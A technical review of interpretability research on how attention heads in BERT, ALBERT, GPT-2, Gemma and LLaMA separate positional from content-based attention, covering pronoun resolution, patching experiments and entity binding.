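For keys and queries of length one, this limit is about 0.07 at 17 tokens and 0.002 at 100 tokens. A symbolic head only has to fit the distinct symbols onto the circle, and a longer text doesn't necessarily contain more of them. If the pairs rotate, its gap also shrinks as the text gets longer, but much more slowly when the rotation is slow.

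One-step versions of the tasks showed a similar contrast in GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched off. At 100 tokens, all three models scored above 65% on letters and below 10% on numbers. The researchers did not examine these models' heads, and exact counting may be hard for them for other reasons.

The comparison suggests that a head that matches content should still find a pronoun's antecedent when filler separates the two. It is weaker evidence about recency, because the number task requires an exact distance, while a head that favours the nearer noun only has to rank two distances. That preference could therefore persist in long texts where counting fails.

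### Moving vectors and rewriting the text

The definitions and the exclusion theorem concern fixed vectors that change places. In the Gemma experiments, the researchers swapped sentences in the prompt, so the model processed the rewritten text from the beginning. The practical scores therefore measure the effect of rewriting, and the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

In later layers the two operations can give opposite results, because earlier layers may already have added position information to a token's vector. Suppose an early head marks Alice as the first person mentioned, and a later head attends to whichever token has that mark. If a researcher moves Alice's vector, the mark and the later head's attention move with it, so the head counts as symbolic. If the researcher instead rewrites the text so that Bob comes first, Bob gets the mark and the head's attention stays on the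 first position. The head then counts as positional, which is the more accurate description.

The problem is worse for GPT-2 and BERT, which add a position vector to each token at the input. If that vector moves with the token, the matching score does not depend on the token's new position. Every head would then count as symbolic, even one that always attends to the previous token. For these models, only rewriting the text gives a meaningful test.

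Rewriting the text can also hide a position code. If the question is about Alice, earlier layers might compute that she was mentioned first, so the query matches the "first" mark. After the swap she is second, and the query matches the "second" mark. The head attends to Alice in both versions and its symbolic score is 1, even though it is matching order codes, which models do use to retrieve names. To detect this, a researcher could rewrite the text but patch in the query vector from the original run. A head that matches order codes would then attend to whoever is now first.

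A symbolic score of 1 also doesn't show that a head responds to the question, because a fixed preference for Alice's sentence would produce the same score. Researchers still need a cue swap, here asking about someone else.

A head can find the sentence that contains the answer by matching identical words, because the name in the question also appears in that sentence. This method cannot link a pronoun to its referent, since "she" and "girl" are different words, and "she" can fit two women's names equally well. Many symbolic heads in Gemma may therefore only match words and contribute little to pronoun resolution.

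### Other measures of position

The number of heads that count as positional depends heavily on the measure. Thornton (2026), in *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, averaged each head's attention over several texts and tested whether the average pattern stays the same when shifted along the text. By this standard, only 7 of 144 heads are positional in GPT-2 small, 11 of 144 in BERT-base and 10 of 208 in Gemma 2 2B.

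Thornton also replaced heads in GPT-2 small with fixed patterns that depend only on distance. Replacing the six most positional heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.3%. That is good evidence that these heads hardly use content.

The remaining heads are not necessarily content-driven. A head that always attends to the first token fails Thornton's test because the distance to that token keeps growing, but it is positional under Urrutia and colleagues' definition. When Thornton replaced the attention of seven supposed content heads in GPT-2 small with each head's average pattern, using the same pattern for every text, perplexity did not rise.

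Neither measure shows how steeply attention falls with distance. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, using GPT-2 models they trained themselves. Their prompts listed 500 common tokens in random order and then repeated the list. For each token in the second list, they recorded the head's score for every token in the first list and arranged the scores by distance from the matching token. Random order removes most effects of meaning and grammar, and they averaged the results over ten orders.

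After training, most heads showed some preference for recent tokens, early tokens or tokens near an earlier copy of the current token. Induction heads match content, because they find that earlier copy and attend to the token after it. In the GPT-2 small model trained on Wikipedia text, they also favoured recent tokens. Their scores rose by an average of about 0.003 for each token nearer to the query, up from zero before training.

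The slope is gentle. If these are the scores that enter the softmax, a token 100 places nearer gets about 35% more weight, and one ten places nearer gets only 3% more, which would hardly matter between two nouns in one sentence. However, the tokens in the first list were mostly hundreds of places from the query, and recency could be much stronger over the short distances between a pronoun and its candidates. For versions trained on a larger web dataset, the researchers did not calculate a slope because the curves were often not straight.

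### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Once a researcher knows that a head follows content, the next step is to find out which content. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method for this at Anthropic, called QK attribution after the query and the key. They first use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's vector as a sum of a few features. Each feature is a direction that tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as "first name". A matching score then splits into one term for each pair of features:

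$$z \approx \sum_{a}\sum_{b} f_a\, g_b\, M_{ab}.$$

Here $f_a$ is the strength of feature *a* at the query token, $g_b$ is the strength of feature *b* at the other token, and $M_{ab}$ is how strongly the head matches the two. Further terms cover constants in the decomposition and whatever the features do not capture, making the sum exact.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The heads that carry this name attend to it mainly because it is a name and, more specifically, the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" feature from the keys of selected heads, the model predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally". They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensated.

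The same method could show whether a pronoun head gives "girl" a high score for being female, for being the subject or for something else. Kamath and colleagues note that explaining a score doesn't fully explain the attention weight, which also depends on other tokens' scores. But the scores of tokens other than "girl" and "boy" cancel out of L, so subtracting the terms for "boy" from those for "girl" accounts for the head's whole preference between the two nouns.

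Position is harder to include. Rotary encoding changes $M_{ab}$ with distance, and the researchers describe the method for attention without it, though they expect the method to extend to rotary encoding. They leave positional effects for future work, but mention a case close to coreference in which a text names several people with titles and the head probably has to find the most recent one.

In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella handle competition between tokens by subtracting the average score of all other tokens from the score of the attended token. They then trace the difference back to the smallest set of earlier components that accounts for it. For a pronoun head, this could show whether the signal that singles out the antecedent comes from components that encode gender, grammatical role or order of mention.

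## Controlled sentence tests inside BERT and ALBERT

Clark and colleagues scored BERT's heads on ordinary text, where distance, gender and grammatical role vary together. Two other studies used constructed sentences: one measured attention in BERT, and the other patched individual heads in ALBERT to trace how a single word changes which noun a pronoun refers to. Neither study swapped the order of the nouns, which limits what they can show about recency.

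### The confusion score

*Open Sesame* (Lin, Tan and Frank, 2019) measured how far BERT's attention from a reflexive pronoun, such as "himself", favours the antecedent over one or two distractors. Reflexives suit this test because grammar restricts what they can refer to. In "The lord that can hurt the prince could comfort himself", "himself" must refer to the lord. "The prince" is nearer and matches in gender, but "himself" cannot refer to it because it is inside a relative clause.

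For each layer $\ell$, the researchers added up the attention weights from the reflexive to the tokens of a noun phrase *x* and averaged the result over the layer's *A* heads:

$$a_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{h=1}^{A}\sum_{j \in x} \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{j}$$

The confusion score compares this average for the antecedent, $x_1$, with the total for all the candidates:

$$\text{conf}_\ell = -\log_2 \frac{a_\ell(x_1)}{\sum_i a_\ell(x_i)}$$

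The score is 0 if the antecedent gets all of the attention that goes to the candidates, and 1 if it gets half. Equal attention to three candidates gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58. With one distractor, the score equals log₂(1 + 2⁻ᴸ), where L is the log ratio of the averaged weights on the antecedent and the distractor. Like L, the score does not depend on how much attention goes to the rest of the sentence.

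### Eight kinds of sentence

Lin and colleagues generated 10,000 sentences of each kind and ran them through BERT-base. A distractor can be the object, as in "The lord could comfort the wizard by himself", or a noun in a relative clause after "the lord", such as "the prince". Some sentences have both. The table gives the mean score over sentences and layers. The last column converts that score into the antecedent's approximate share of the candidates' attention.

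| Noun in relative clause | Object | Confusion score | Share for "the lord" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | wizard | 1.01 | 50% |
| none | witch | 0.92 | 53% |
| prince | none | 0.99 | 50% |
| princess | none | 0.89 | 54% |
| prince | wizard | 1.57 | 34% |
| princess | wizard | 1.52 | 35% |
| prince | witch | 1.49 | 36% |
| princess | witch | 1.39 | 38% |

When every distractor has the right gender, the lord gets almost exactly an even share of the attention. Giving one distractor the wrong gender raises the lord's share by only a few points. In the three examples with a wizard, "himself" could conceivably refer to the wizard, so attention to him is not clearly a mistake. But the prince in the relative clause gets as much attention as the lord does, although "himself" cannot grammatically refer to him.

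These averages are weak evidence about individual heads. Suppose one head in a layer gives the antecedent a weight of 0.6 and the distractor 0.05, while the other 11 heads give 0.2 to each. The layer's score is then about 0.85, which is close to 1, the score for no preference. If half the heads followed the antecedent and half followed the nearest noun equally strongly, the score would be exactly 1. So head 5-4 could be attending mostly to the antecedent in these sentences without changing the scores in the table much.

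An even share is not evidence against recency either. In all eight examples, the lord is the subject, the first noun and the noun furthest from "himself". A preference for near nouns would lower his share, but a preference for subjects or first nouns would raise it, and the two effects could cancel out.

### Distance and grammatical structure

The researchers also fitted a regression to the scores. Adding an object noun raised confusion by 0.60 if its gender matched the reflexive and by 0.50 if it did not. For a noun in a relative clause, the figures were 0.57 and 0.49. Most of each increase comes from having one more candidate, because going from two candidates to three raises the score by 0.58 when attention is spread evenly.

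The differences between the coefficients are more informative. Matching gender adds 0.08 to 0.10. An object adds 0.03 more than a noun in a relative clause when both match in gender, and 0.01 more when neither does. All the coefficients are highly significant, but with 10,000 sentences of each kind, even trivial differences would be.

Lin and colleagues interpret the extra confusion from objects as sensitivity to grammatical structure, since an object, unlike a noun in a relative clause, can be the antecedent of a reflexive. But the object is also nearer to the reflexive. In the sentence with both the prince and the wizard, "wizard" is two words before "himself" and "prince" is six. Recency alone could therefore produce the difference.

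Their sentences about verbs come closer to doing so. The confusion score for attention from the verb to its subject was 0.97 for "The cat near the dog does sleep" and 0.85 for "The cat that can comfort the dog does sleep". In both, the dog stands directly before "does". The relative clause moves the cat from four words back to six, so recency predicts more confusion, but the score fell. This favours structure over distance. However, the grammar that generated the sentences also allows clauses such as "that the dog can comfort", which move the dog away from the verb. If the average scores include these, distance could explain part of the fall.

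### Changes across BERT's layers

Confusion fell by about 0.03 per layer for reflexives and 0.06 for verbs. In "The lord could comfort the wizard by himself", the reflexive trend would raise the lord's share of the attention on the two nouns from roughly 44% in layer 1 to 56% in layer 12. That would fit either a mild early preference for the nearer noun that later layers reverse or, equally well, a growing preference for subjects or first nouns.

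Probes gave clearer evidence about structure. Lin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise a sentence's main auxiliary verb from its vector, using only sentences in which the main auxiliary was the first one. They then tested it on sentences such as "The cat that can meow will sleep", where the main auxiliary, "will", comes second. The classifier was almost always right with vectors from layers 4 to 11 of BERT-base. A similar test on subject nouns had mixed results and failed with possessives such as "the queen's bee".

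A third classifier had to recognise the word at a given position, such as the fifth. It was nearly perfect with vectors from layers 1 to 3 but much worse from layer 4 onwards, especially for later positions. So BERT seems to lose some exact information about position as it builds up information about structure. Confusion also rose briefly at layer 4, and the researchers do not explain why.

### Reversing the antecedent

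Sentences in which a pronoun's antecedent is sometimes the nearer noun and sometimes the farther one would help to separate the explanations. Lepori and McCoy (2020) used such sentences in *Picking BERT's Brain*. In "The person believes that the politician loves himself", the antecedent is "politician". If "him" replaces "himself", then of the two nouns, only "person" can be the antecedent. This is a cue swap, and both nouns are subjects.

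They examined the pronoun's vector in BERT-base's last layer rather than its attention. In random samples of 200 sentences, they measured the difference between every pair of pronoun vectors. They then built an artificial vector for each sentence by combining a standard vector for the pronoun with one for the antecedent, and measured the differences between the same pairs. The two sets of measurements will correlate if BERT's pronoun vectors tend to be similar when the antecedents are similar. They also built a parallel set of artificial vectors using the other noun in place of the antecedent.

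With "himself", the correlation was 0.717 for antecedents and 0.696 for the other nouns. With "him", it was 0.726 and 0.715. The antecedent had the higher correlation whether or not it was the nearer noun, so a fixed preference for one position cannot explain the result. The difference was about twice as large when the antecedent was nearer, which might suggest some preference for the nearer noun, but Lepori and McCoy caution against comparing the two sentence types.

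A rule that depends on the pronoun could still produce this pattern, for example by linking "himself" to the last noun and "him" to the one before it. A model using that rule would get the sentence about the lord and the prince wrong, because the last noun before "himself" is not its referent. A good test set for reflexives therefore needs both constructions.

### Paul and George

Grammar determines the answer in all of these sentences. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) studies cases where the answer depends on meaning. It uses 38 pairs from the Winograd schemas and 162 from WinoGrande, with four versions of each.

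| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaning | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't [successful / available]. |
| Meaning and agreement | They tried to call George but ___ [weren't successful / wasn't available]. |
| Agreement only | They tried to call George but ___ [weren't / wasn't] ___. |
| Synonyms | Paul tried to call George but he wasn't [accessible / available]. |

The model has to predict a hidden word at the blank, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave the two nouns there. Here L is log₂ of the ratio of the probability of "Paul" to the probability of "George". The strict criterion, pair accuracy, requires L to be positive with "successful" and negative with "available". The weak criterion only requires L to be higher with "successful" than with "available".

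Suppose L is 3 with "successful" and 1 with "available". The pair passes the weak test but fails the strict one, because the model favors Paul both times. The model's fixed preference for Paul is the average of the two values, 2, and the cue's effect is half their difference, 1. In general, a pair passes the weak test if the cue has any effect in the right direction, and the strict test only if that effect is larger than the fixed preference.

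| Model | Meaning, strict | Meaning, weak | Agreement only, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 11.0% | 59.5% | 81.5% |
| BERT-large | 15.5% | 65.0% | 81.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 12.5% | 70.0% | 64.0% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 31.5% | 81.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4 | 51.0% | not measured | not measured |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 67.3% | not measured | not measured |
| Humans | 94.1% | not measured | not measured |

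These scores are out of date. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that by 2024 even the open model Gemma 2 27B scored 83.7% on WinoGrande, although that figure is based on individual sentences, not pairs.

In half of the pairs, ALBERT-xxlarge responded to the cue in the right direction but still preferred the same noun. BERT-large did the same in 49.5% of pairs. On the strict test, both BERT models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, and that result alone would suggest that they ignored the cue.

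### Patching ALBERT

ALBERT-xxlarge has 12 layers with 64 attention heads each, and every layer uses the same weights. Head 8 performs the same computation on different vectors in each layer, so researchers can follow one head through the whole model. Yamakoshi and colleagues numbered the layers from 0 to 11.

They ran both sentences of a pair, copied an activation from one run into the other, and measured the change in the model's preference for the right noun, $N_A$, over the wrong one, $N_B$:

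$$E = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(N_A)\,/\,P_{\text{before}}(N_B)}{P_{\text{after}}(N_A)\,/\,P_{\text{after}}(N_B)}$$

If Paul is eight times as probable as George before the patch and twice as probable after it, this odds ratio is 4. Paul is still the more probable answer, but by a much smaller margin. A ratio of 1 means the patch had no effect, and a ratio below 1 means the original activation was pushing the model towards the wrong noun. The measure ignores absolute probabilities, so it can be noisy when the model assigns both nouns very low probabilities.

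The main analysis used only pairs that ALBERT got right under the strict criterion in both the meaning and the agreement-only versions, apparently 58 of the 200. The researchers first patched whole tokens, replacing a token's entire vector at one layer. Patching the cue word in early layers reversed the model's preference, and this effect began to fade around layer 9. Patching began to have an effect at layer 6 for the blank, layer 7 for other words, and layer 9 for the two nouns. In the Paul and George sentence, the words "tried to call" and the comma after them mattered early. So information from the cue spreads to other parts of the sentence before it reaches the nouns.

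The researchers then patched the parts of each head separately. Replacing a token's value vector changes the information the head takes from that token. Replacing its key changes how strongly other tokens attend to it, and replacing its query changes which tokens it attends to. Replacing the head's output at a token changes everything the head adds there. After correction for multiple tests, 23 of the 64 heads had a significant effect on the answer through their output in at least one layer, and 11 remained significant at the stricter threshold of 0.001.

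Five of them illustrate the path from the cue to the answer.

| Head | Part patched | Layer | Apparent function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Value at the cue word | 6 | Carries the cue to other words |
| 8 | Value at the cue word | 10 | Carries the cue to other words |
| 45 | Output at the two nouns | 8 | Passes the information to the nouns |
| 53 | Output at the two nouns | 11 | Passes the information to the nouns |
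| 60 | Key at the two nouns | 11 | Attends from the blank to one of the nouns |

Each head can act in several layers, so the layers don't form a neat sequence. But patching the nouns' keys in head 60 changes the answer, so the nouns' vectors must already differ between the two sentences in a way that affects head 60's attention. Earlier heads seem to have marked one noun as the better fit, and head 60 follows the referent by attending to that mark. Head 60's attention weights alone would suggest that it resolves the pronoun, but much of the resolution happens earlier.

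Information reached the blank more directly when the sentences differed only in verb agreement ("wasn't" or "weren't"). The effect was concentrated at the blank from about layer 7, and head 8 mainly carried information there straight from the verb. So a head that researchers find using number or gender cues may not be the one that matters when the answer depends on meaning. RoBERTa-large showed a similar layer-by-layer pattern, but smaller models did not.

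### Lexical shortcuts and redundant heads

Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest that ALBERT may build a simple model of the situation, such as one person trying to reach another. They also acknowledge that the path might carry only associations between words, because "pie" is a better answer than "boat" in a sentence that ends in "___ was tasty", whatever comes before.

To check, they compared the cue word's input vector with those of the two nouns and chose the more similar noun. This rule got both sentences right in about 16% of the 200 pairs, and in only nine or ten of the 63 pairs that ALBERT solved under the strict criterion. Simple similarity is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test is limited because a model can learn that "tasty" and "pie" go together without their having similar input vectors. A more direct check would be to delete the start of the sentence and see whether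 ALBERT still picks the right noun.

The synonym version also leaves open whether the model relies on word associations. Patching between "accessible" and "available" had no significant effect, so changing a word is not enough to change the answer. But synonyms have similar associations, so a model that relied on associations would also treat them alike. Pairs with two names, like Paul and George, are better evidence because neither name is strongly associated with being available.

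Backup heads can also hide each other's effects from patching, as they can from ablation, so the count of 23 heads could be too low. It could also be too high, because if several heads produce an effect only in combination, patching any one of them can disrupt it, and each appears to make its own contribution. Testing every combination of the 64 heads would resolve this, but there are far too many.

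### Cue swaps and order swaps

In all 200 pairs, both nouns come before the blank and the second is nearer to it. Recency therefore cannot explain why ALBERT changes its answer from Paul to George, or why the patches have an effect. But the fixed preferences that cause so many strict failures could come from recency, grammatical role or the particular nouns.

Swapping the two names in a sentence can show whether a model prefers a position or a particular name. The sentence about Paul and George still makes sense after the swap, and *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining and Sentence Structure Modelling for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019) uses it as an example of this. The values of L below are invented and describe two models with equally strong fixed preferences.

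| Sentence | Favours the first noun | Favours "Paul" |
|---|---|---|
| Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't successful. | 3 | 3 |
| Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't available. | 1 | 1 |
| George tried to call Paul but ___ wasn't successful. | −3 | 1 |
| George tried to call Paul but ___ wasn't available. | −1 | 3 |

The two models give identical results on the original pair, and each gets two of the four sentences right, so they differ only on the sentences with exchanged names. The position effect is half the difference between the average L in the two orders. For the model that favours the first noun, the averages are 2 and −2, so the effect is 2 towards the further noun. For the other model, both averages are 2, so the effect is zero. The caller is always the first noun here, so a passive or similar control is still needed to separate position from role.

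Abdou and colleagues made such a measurement by swapping the order of the nouns. BERT-large chose the second noun in 56% to 76% of cases, whichever order the nouns were in. This held when the tense, number, gender or names were changed, but not in the passive version. Applying the same design to ALBERT's heads would mean patching all four versions of each sentence and checking whether head 60's attention also depends on which noun is nearer.

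### Preferences in other languages

Not all BERT models show the preference for the second noun. Yang (2025), in *Language Models at the Syntax-Semantics Interface*, tested 21 models, 11 of them encoders, on the Chinese reflexive *ziji*. Unlike "himself", *ziji* can refer to someone outside its own clause, so in "Jack knew that Mary trusted *ziji*" it can mean either person. The verb can show which one is meant, since people flatter others but reflect on themselves. With "flattered" in place of "trusted", *ziji* means Jack, and with "reflected on", it means Mary.

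*Ziji* has no gender, so Yang added a second clause that made the meaning explicit, as in "If Jack knew that Mary trusted *ziji*, then Mary trusted him". Yang then checked which continuation each model assigned a higher probability. No model consistently matched native speakers. Most relied heavily on word order and responded better to differences between nouns, such as a person and a letter, than to differences between verbs.

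The original Chinese BERT model favoured the more distant noun, which is the opposite of a recency preference. A general preference for subjects cannot explain this because Jack and Mary are both subjects. The model may favour the first noun or the subject of the main clause. Either way, the encoder architecture does not by itself create a preference for the nearest noun.

Preferences can also change from layer to layer. In "The pilot saw the engineer before he went home", English readers tend to take "he" to be the pilot, while French readers of the equivalent sentence tend to choose the engineer. In *(Where) do LLMs learn cross-linguistic pronoun biases?*, Schulz compared English BERT with CamemBERT, a French model, on 16 such sentences in each language. At every layer, Schulz measured how much more similar the pronoun's vector was to the object's than to the subject's, and correlated this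 difference with how often people chose the object.

The correlation was 0.50 at layer 1, fell to −0.43 at layer 7, and reached 0.71 to 0.75 at layers 9 to 11. It disappeared at layer 12, where both models leaned towards the object. Schulz suggests that the models learn each language's preference but that other demands interfere with it near the output. If so, this is a reason not to judge a model's knowledge of pronouns from its last layer alone.

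However, the correlations appear to combine both languages. They could be high just because CamemBERT's vectors favour objects more than BERT's do, even if neither model distinguished one sentence from another. The object is also the nearer noun in every item, so the bias at layer 12 could reflect grammatical role, order of mention or recency.

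## Position codes in name and entity retrieval

Yamakoshi and colleagues patched ALBERT's heads but kept the two nouns in the same order. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) patched the heads of GPT-2 small on prompts with the names in either order, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". Across both orders, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the heads that supply the answer attended mainly to the right name. Patching showed that these heads depend mostly on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening pair, although an order swap alone would suggest that they follow the person.

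### The circuit for repeated names

A model can solve these prompts by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this. The main path has three steps. Layers are numbered from 0, so head 9-6 is in the tenth layer.

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads reach the same place indirectly. Earlier heads have already copied "John" onto the next word, "went", and the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went". Both groups add information about where "John" first appeared.
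2. At the last token, "to", four S-inhibition heads (7-3, 7-9, 8-6 and 8-10) attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51 and copy this information to the last token. The S stands for the subject, here John.
3. Name-mover heads (9-6, 9-9 and 10-0) form their queries from the last token's vector. The copied information lowers their weight on "John", so they attend mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy that name to the output.

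The researchers traced this path backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's contribution only along its direct connections to chosen later components and so excludes effects that pass through other heads. When they used prompts with three unrelated names to patch the connection from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers put more weight on the first "John" and less on "Mary".

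The circuit is a good but incomplete description. When the researchers kept it and replaced the output of every other head with an average, the model retained 87% of its preference for the right name. But removing all three name movers from the full model lowered that preference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. The researchers also searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and some of the differences were nearly as large as the original preference.

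GPT-2 also seems to rely more on repetition than on who gives something to whom. The researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part in which John gives something, so that both names appeared twice. The answer is still clear to a reader, but the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of the originals. When the added sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

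### Separating the name from its place

The S-inhibition heads could be carrying the repeated name or the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. To separate them, they ran the model on the original prompt but replaced the four heads' outputs with those from other prompts. They measured the logit difference, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Mary" to that of "John". The table shows example prompts for the six conditions.

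| Source of the four heads' outputs | Repeated name | Its first place | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John ..., John gave | John | second | 3.55 |
| When Anna and Tom ..., Tom gave | unrelated | second | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary ..., Mary gave | Mary | second | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary ..., John gave | John | first | −0.99 |
| When Anna and Tom ..., Anna gave | unrelated | first | −1.96 |
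| When Mary and John ..., Mary gave | Mary | first | −3.16 |

Changing only the repeated name leaves "Mary" about six times as probable as "John". Changing only the place reverses the answer and makes "John" about 2.7 times as probable as "Mary". The two effects roughly add up:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the other position. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. In this formula, position has more than twice the effect of the name. The formula's average error is about 7% of the original logit difference.

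The duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position information. Patching in their outputs from prompts where the repeated name was in the other position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching from prompts with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

"Place" could still mean the fourth token of the prompt, the second name, or six tokens before the repeated "John". The first is unlikely, because the logit difference hardly changed (3.57 instead of 3.56) when the researchers used outputs from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between the two mentions of "John". They expect the signal to be mainly that distance.

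Adding filler words to the prompt could test whether the signal is a distance or marks the second name. In "When Mary and John went to the big new store, John gave", the first "John" is eight tokens before the second. In the original prompt, "Mary" is eight tokens before the second "John". If the signal is a distance, copying it from the longer prompt into the original should make the model less likely to answer "Mary". If it marks the second name, the answer should not change.

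### A warning about patching subspaces

These experiments replaced the heads' whole outputs. Researchers who want to locate a signal more precisely often patch a single direction within a vector, or a subspace made up of several directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. If *a* and *b* are activations from two prompts and *v* is a direction of length one, patching *a* into *b* along *v* gives

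$$b' = b + (v \cdot a - v \cdot b)\,v.$$

Their example is a tiny network that stores its input *x* as (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The output always equals *x* and comes entirely from the third number, because the second is always zero and the first, though it varies with the input, is not used. Suppose a researcher patches from a run on 5 into a run on 1, along the direction that weights the first two numbers equally. The stored numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch makes this direction appear to carry the input, although it contributes nothing to the output in a normal run.

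The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues used training to find the direction that best switched the position signal at the last token in each of two parts of layer 8. One was the hidden layer of the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The other was the residual stream, the token's main vector, to which every component adds its output. They then removed the part of each direction that could not affect the next step. For the residual stream, this was the part that has no effect on the name movers' queries. The table shows how far each patch lowered the logit difference. At 100% the two names are equally probable, and above 100% the wrong name is usually more probable.

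| Patched location | Trained direction | After removing the ineffective part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The feed-forward result is misleading, because most of the effect disappears when the part that should not matter is removed. The residual-stream result holds up. Its direction is also close to the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, and the S-inhibition heads write to it. The warning therefore applies to careless searches for the position signal, and the evidence for the signal still stands.

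Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these effects illusions. They show that the tiny network's third number, which does carry the input, would fail the same test. Patching 5 into 1 along it gives 5, but only 1.8 after removing the part that cannot affect the output. This is a good reason not to treat the test as decisive. But the two groups agree about GPT-2. In Wu and colleagues' replication, patching the residual stream switched the answer as expected in about 70% of cases, compared with 4% for patching the feed-forward network.

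Wu and colleagues also found that patching a trained direction in a single head of layer 8 never switched the answer, whichever head they chose. Patching heads 8-6 and 8-10 together switched it in less than 20% of cases. This measure counts only complete switches, so a head that moved the preference halfway would score zero. Still, the result suggests that a position code can be spread over several heads, so researchers who test heads one at a time may underestimate it.

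### Slot pointers and recency

A code for "the name in second place" points to a slot rather than favoring the nearest name. Recency cannot explain GPT-2's success on this task, because the name nearest the end of the prompt is always the repeated "John", which is wrong. Even between the two names in the opening clause, choosing the nearer one would be right in only one of the two orders. The code works in both orders because the model recomputes it for each prompt.

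As with the order codes earlier, we need to patch in the query from the prompt with the names in the other order to tell a slot pointer from a code for the name. The next table compares three idealised heads. Prompt 1 begins "When Mary and John" and prompt 2 begins "When John and Mary". John is the giver in both. Each entry is the opening name that the head attends to more.

| What the head does | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 2 with the query from prompt 1 |
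|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the nearer name | John | Mary | Mary |
| Avoids the repeated name's slot | Mary | Mary | John |
| Avoids the repeated name | Mary | Mary | Mary |

In the decomposition of L, the first head has a positive position effect *p*. The other two have *p* = 0 and the same positive *s*, so both would count as symbolic. They differ only in the last column, where the patched query still points to the second slot, which Mary now occupies. Patching the S-inhibition heads is a similar test because their outputs shape the name movers' queries. By that test, GPT-2's name movers combine the second and third kinds of behaviour, and the slot has the larger effect.

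### Binding by order

GPT-2 finds the answer in these prompts by eliminating the repeated name. Other tasks give a model one item and require it to retrieve another that was introduced with it. This depends on binding, the model's internal link between the two items. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses prompts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model must name Bob's city.

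They propose that the model gives each pair a binding ID, a vector added to both members of the pair. If *f*(*e*) represents item *e* and *b*(*k*) is the ID of the *k*-th pair, the stored vector is approximately

$$\Gamma(e, k) = f(e) + b(k).$$

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with the same ID as Bob. Names and countries have separate versions of *f* and *b*, but the numbering is the same.

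The researchers tested this in LLaMA 30B. They estimated the difference between the first and second IDs from 500 samples and used it to swap the two countries' IDs. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, meaning the model now linked Alice to Thailand and Bob to France. Swapping the names' IDs had the same effect, and swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

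The IDs follow the order in which pairs appear, but they do not depend on exact token positions. LLaMA's rotary encoding does not alter the stored vectors, so Feng and Steinhardt could change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names had almost no effect on the answers, and swapping those of the two countries had only a small effect. Either swap would have reversed the answers if the binding code were based on token position.

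The small effect for countries looks like recency in the strict sense. A country became more probable when its apparent position moved later, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt correct for this bias by subtracting from each country's score the typical score for its position, first or second. The accuracies above include this correction, so they are good evidence of binding but cannot show how often recency would change an uncorrected answer.

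Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction that represents order more directly. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, beginning for example with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and end with "Box Z contains the". In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the position along this direction of the vector for the box named at the end depends on the box's place in the list. Shifting the vector for Box Z one step along the direction changes the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps change it to "map". Larger shifts sometimes repeat or skip an item, because each place in the list corresponds to a range of values along the direction. The researchers found similar patterns in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia.

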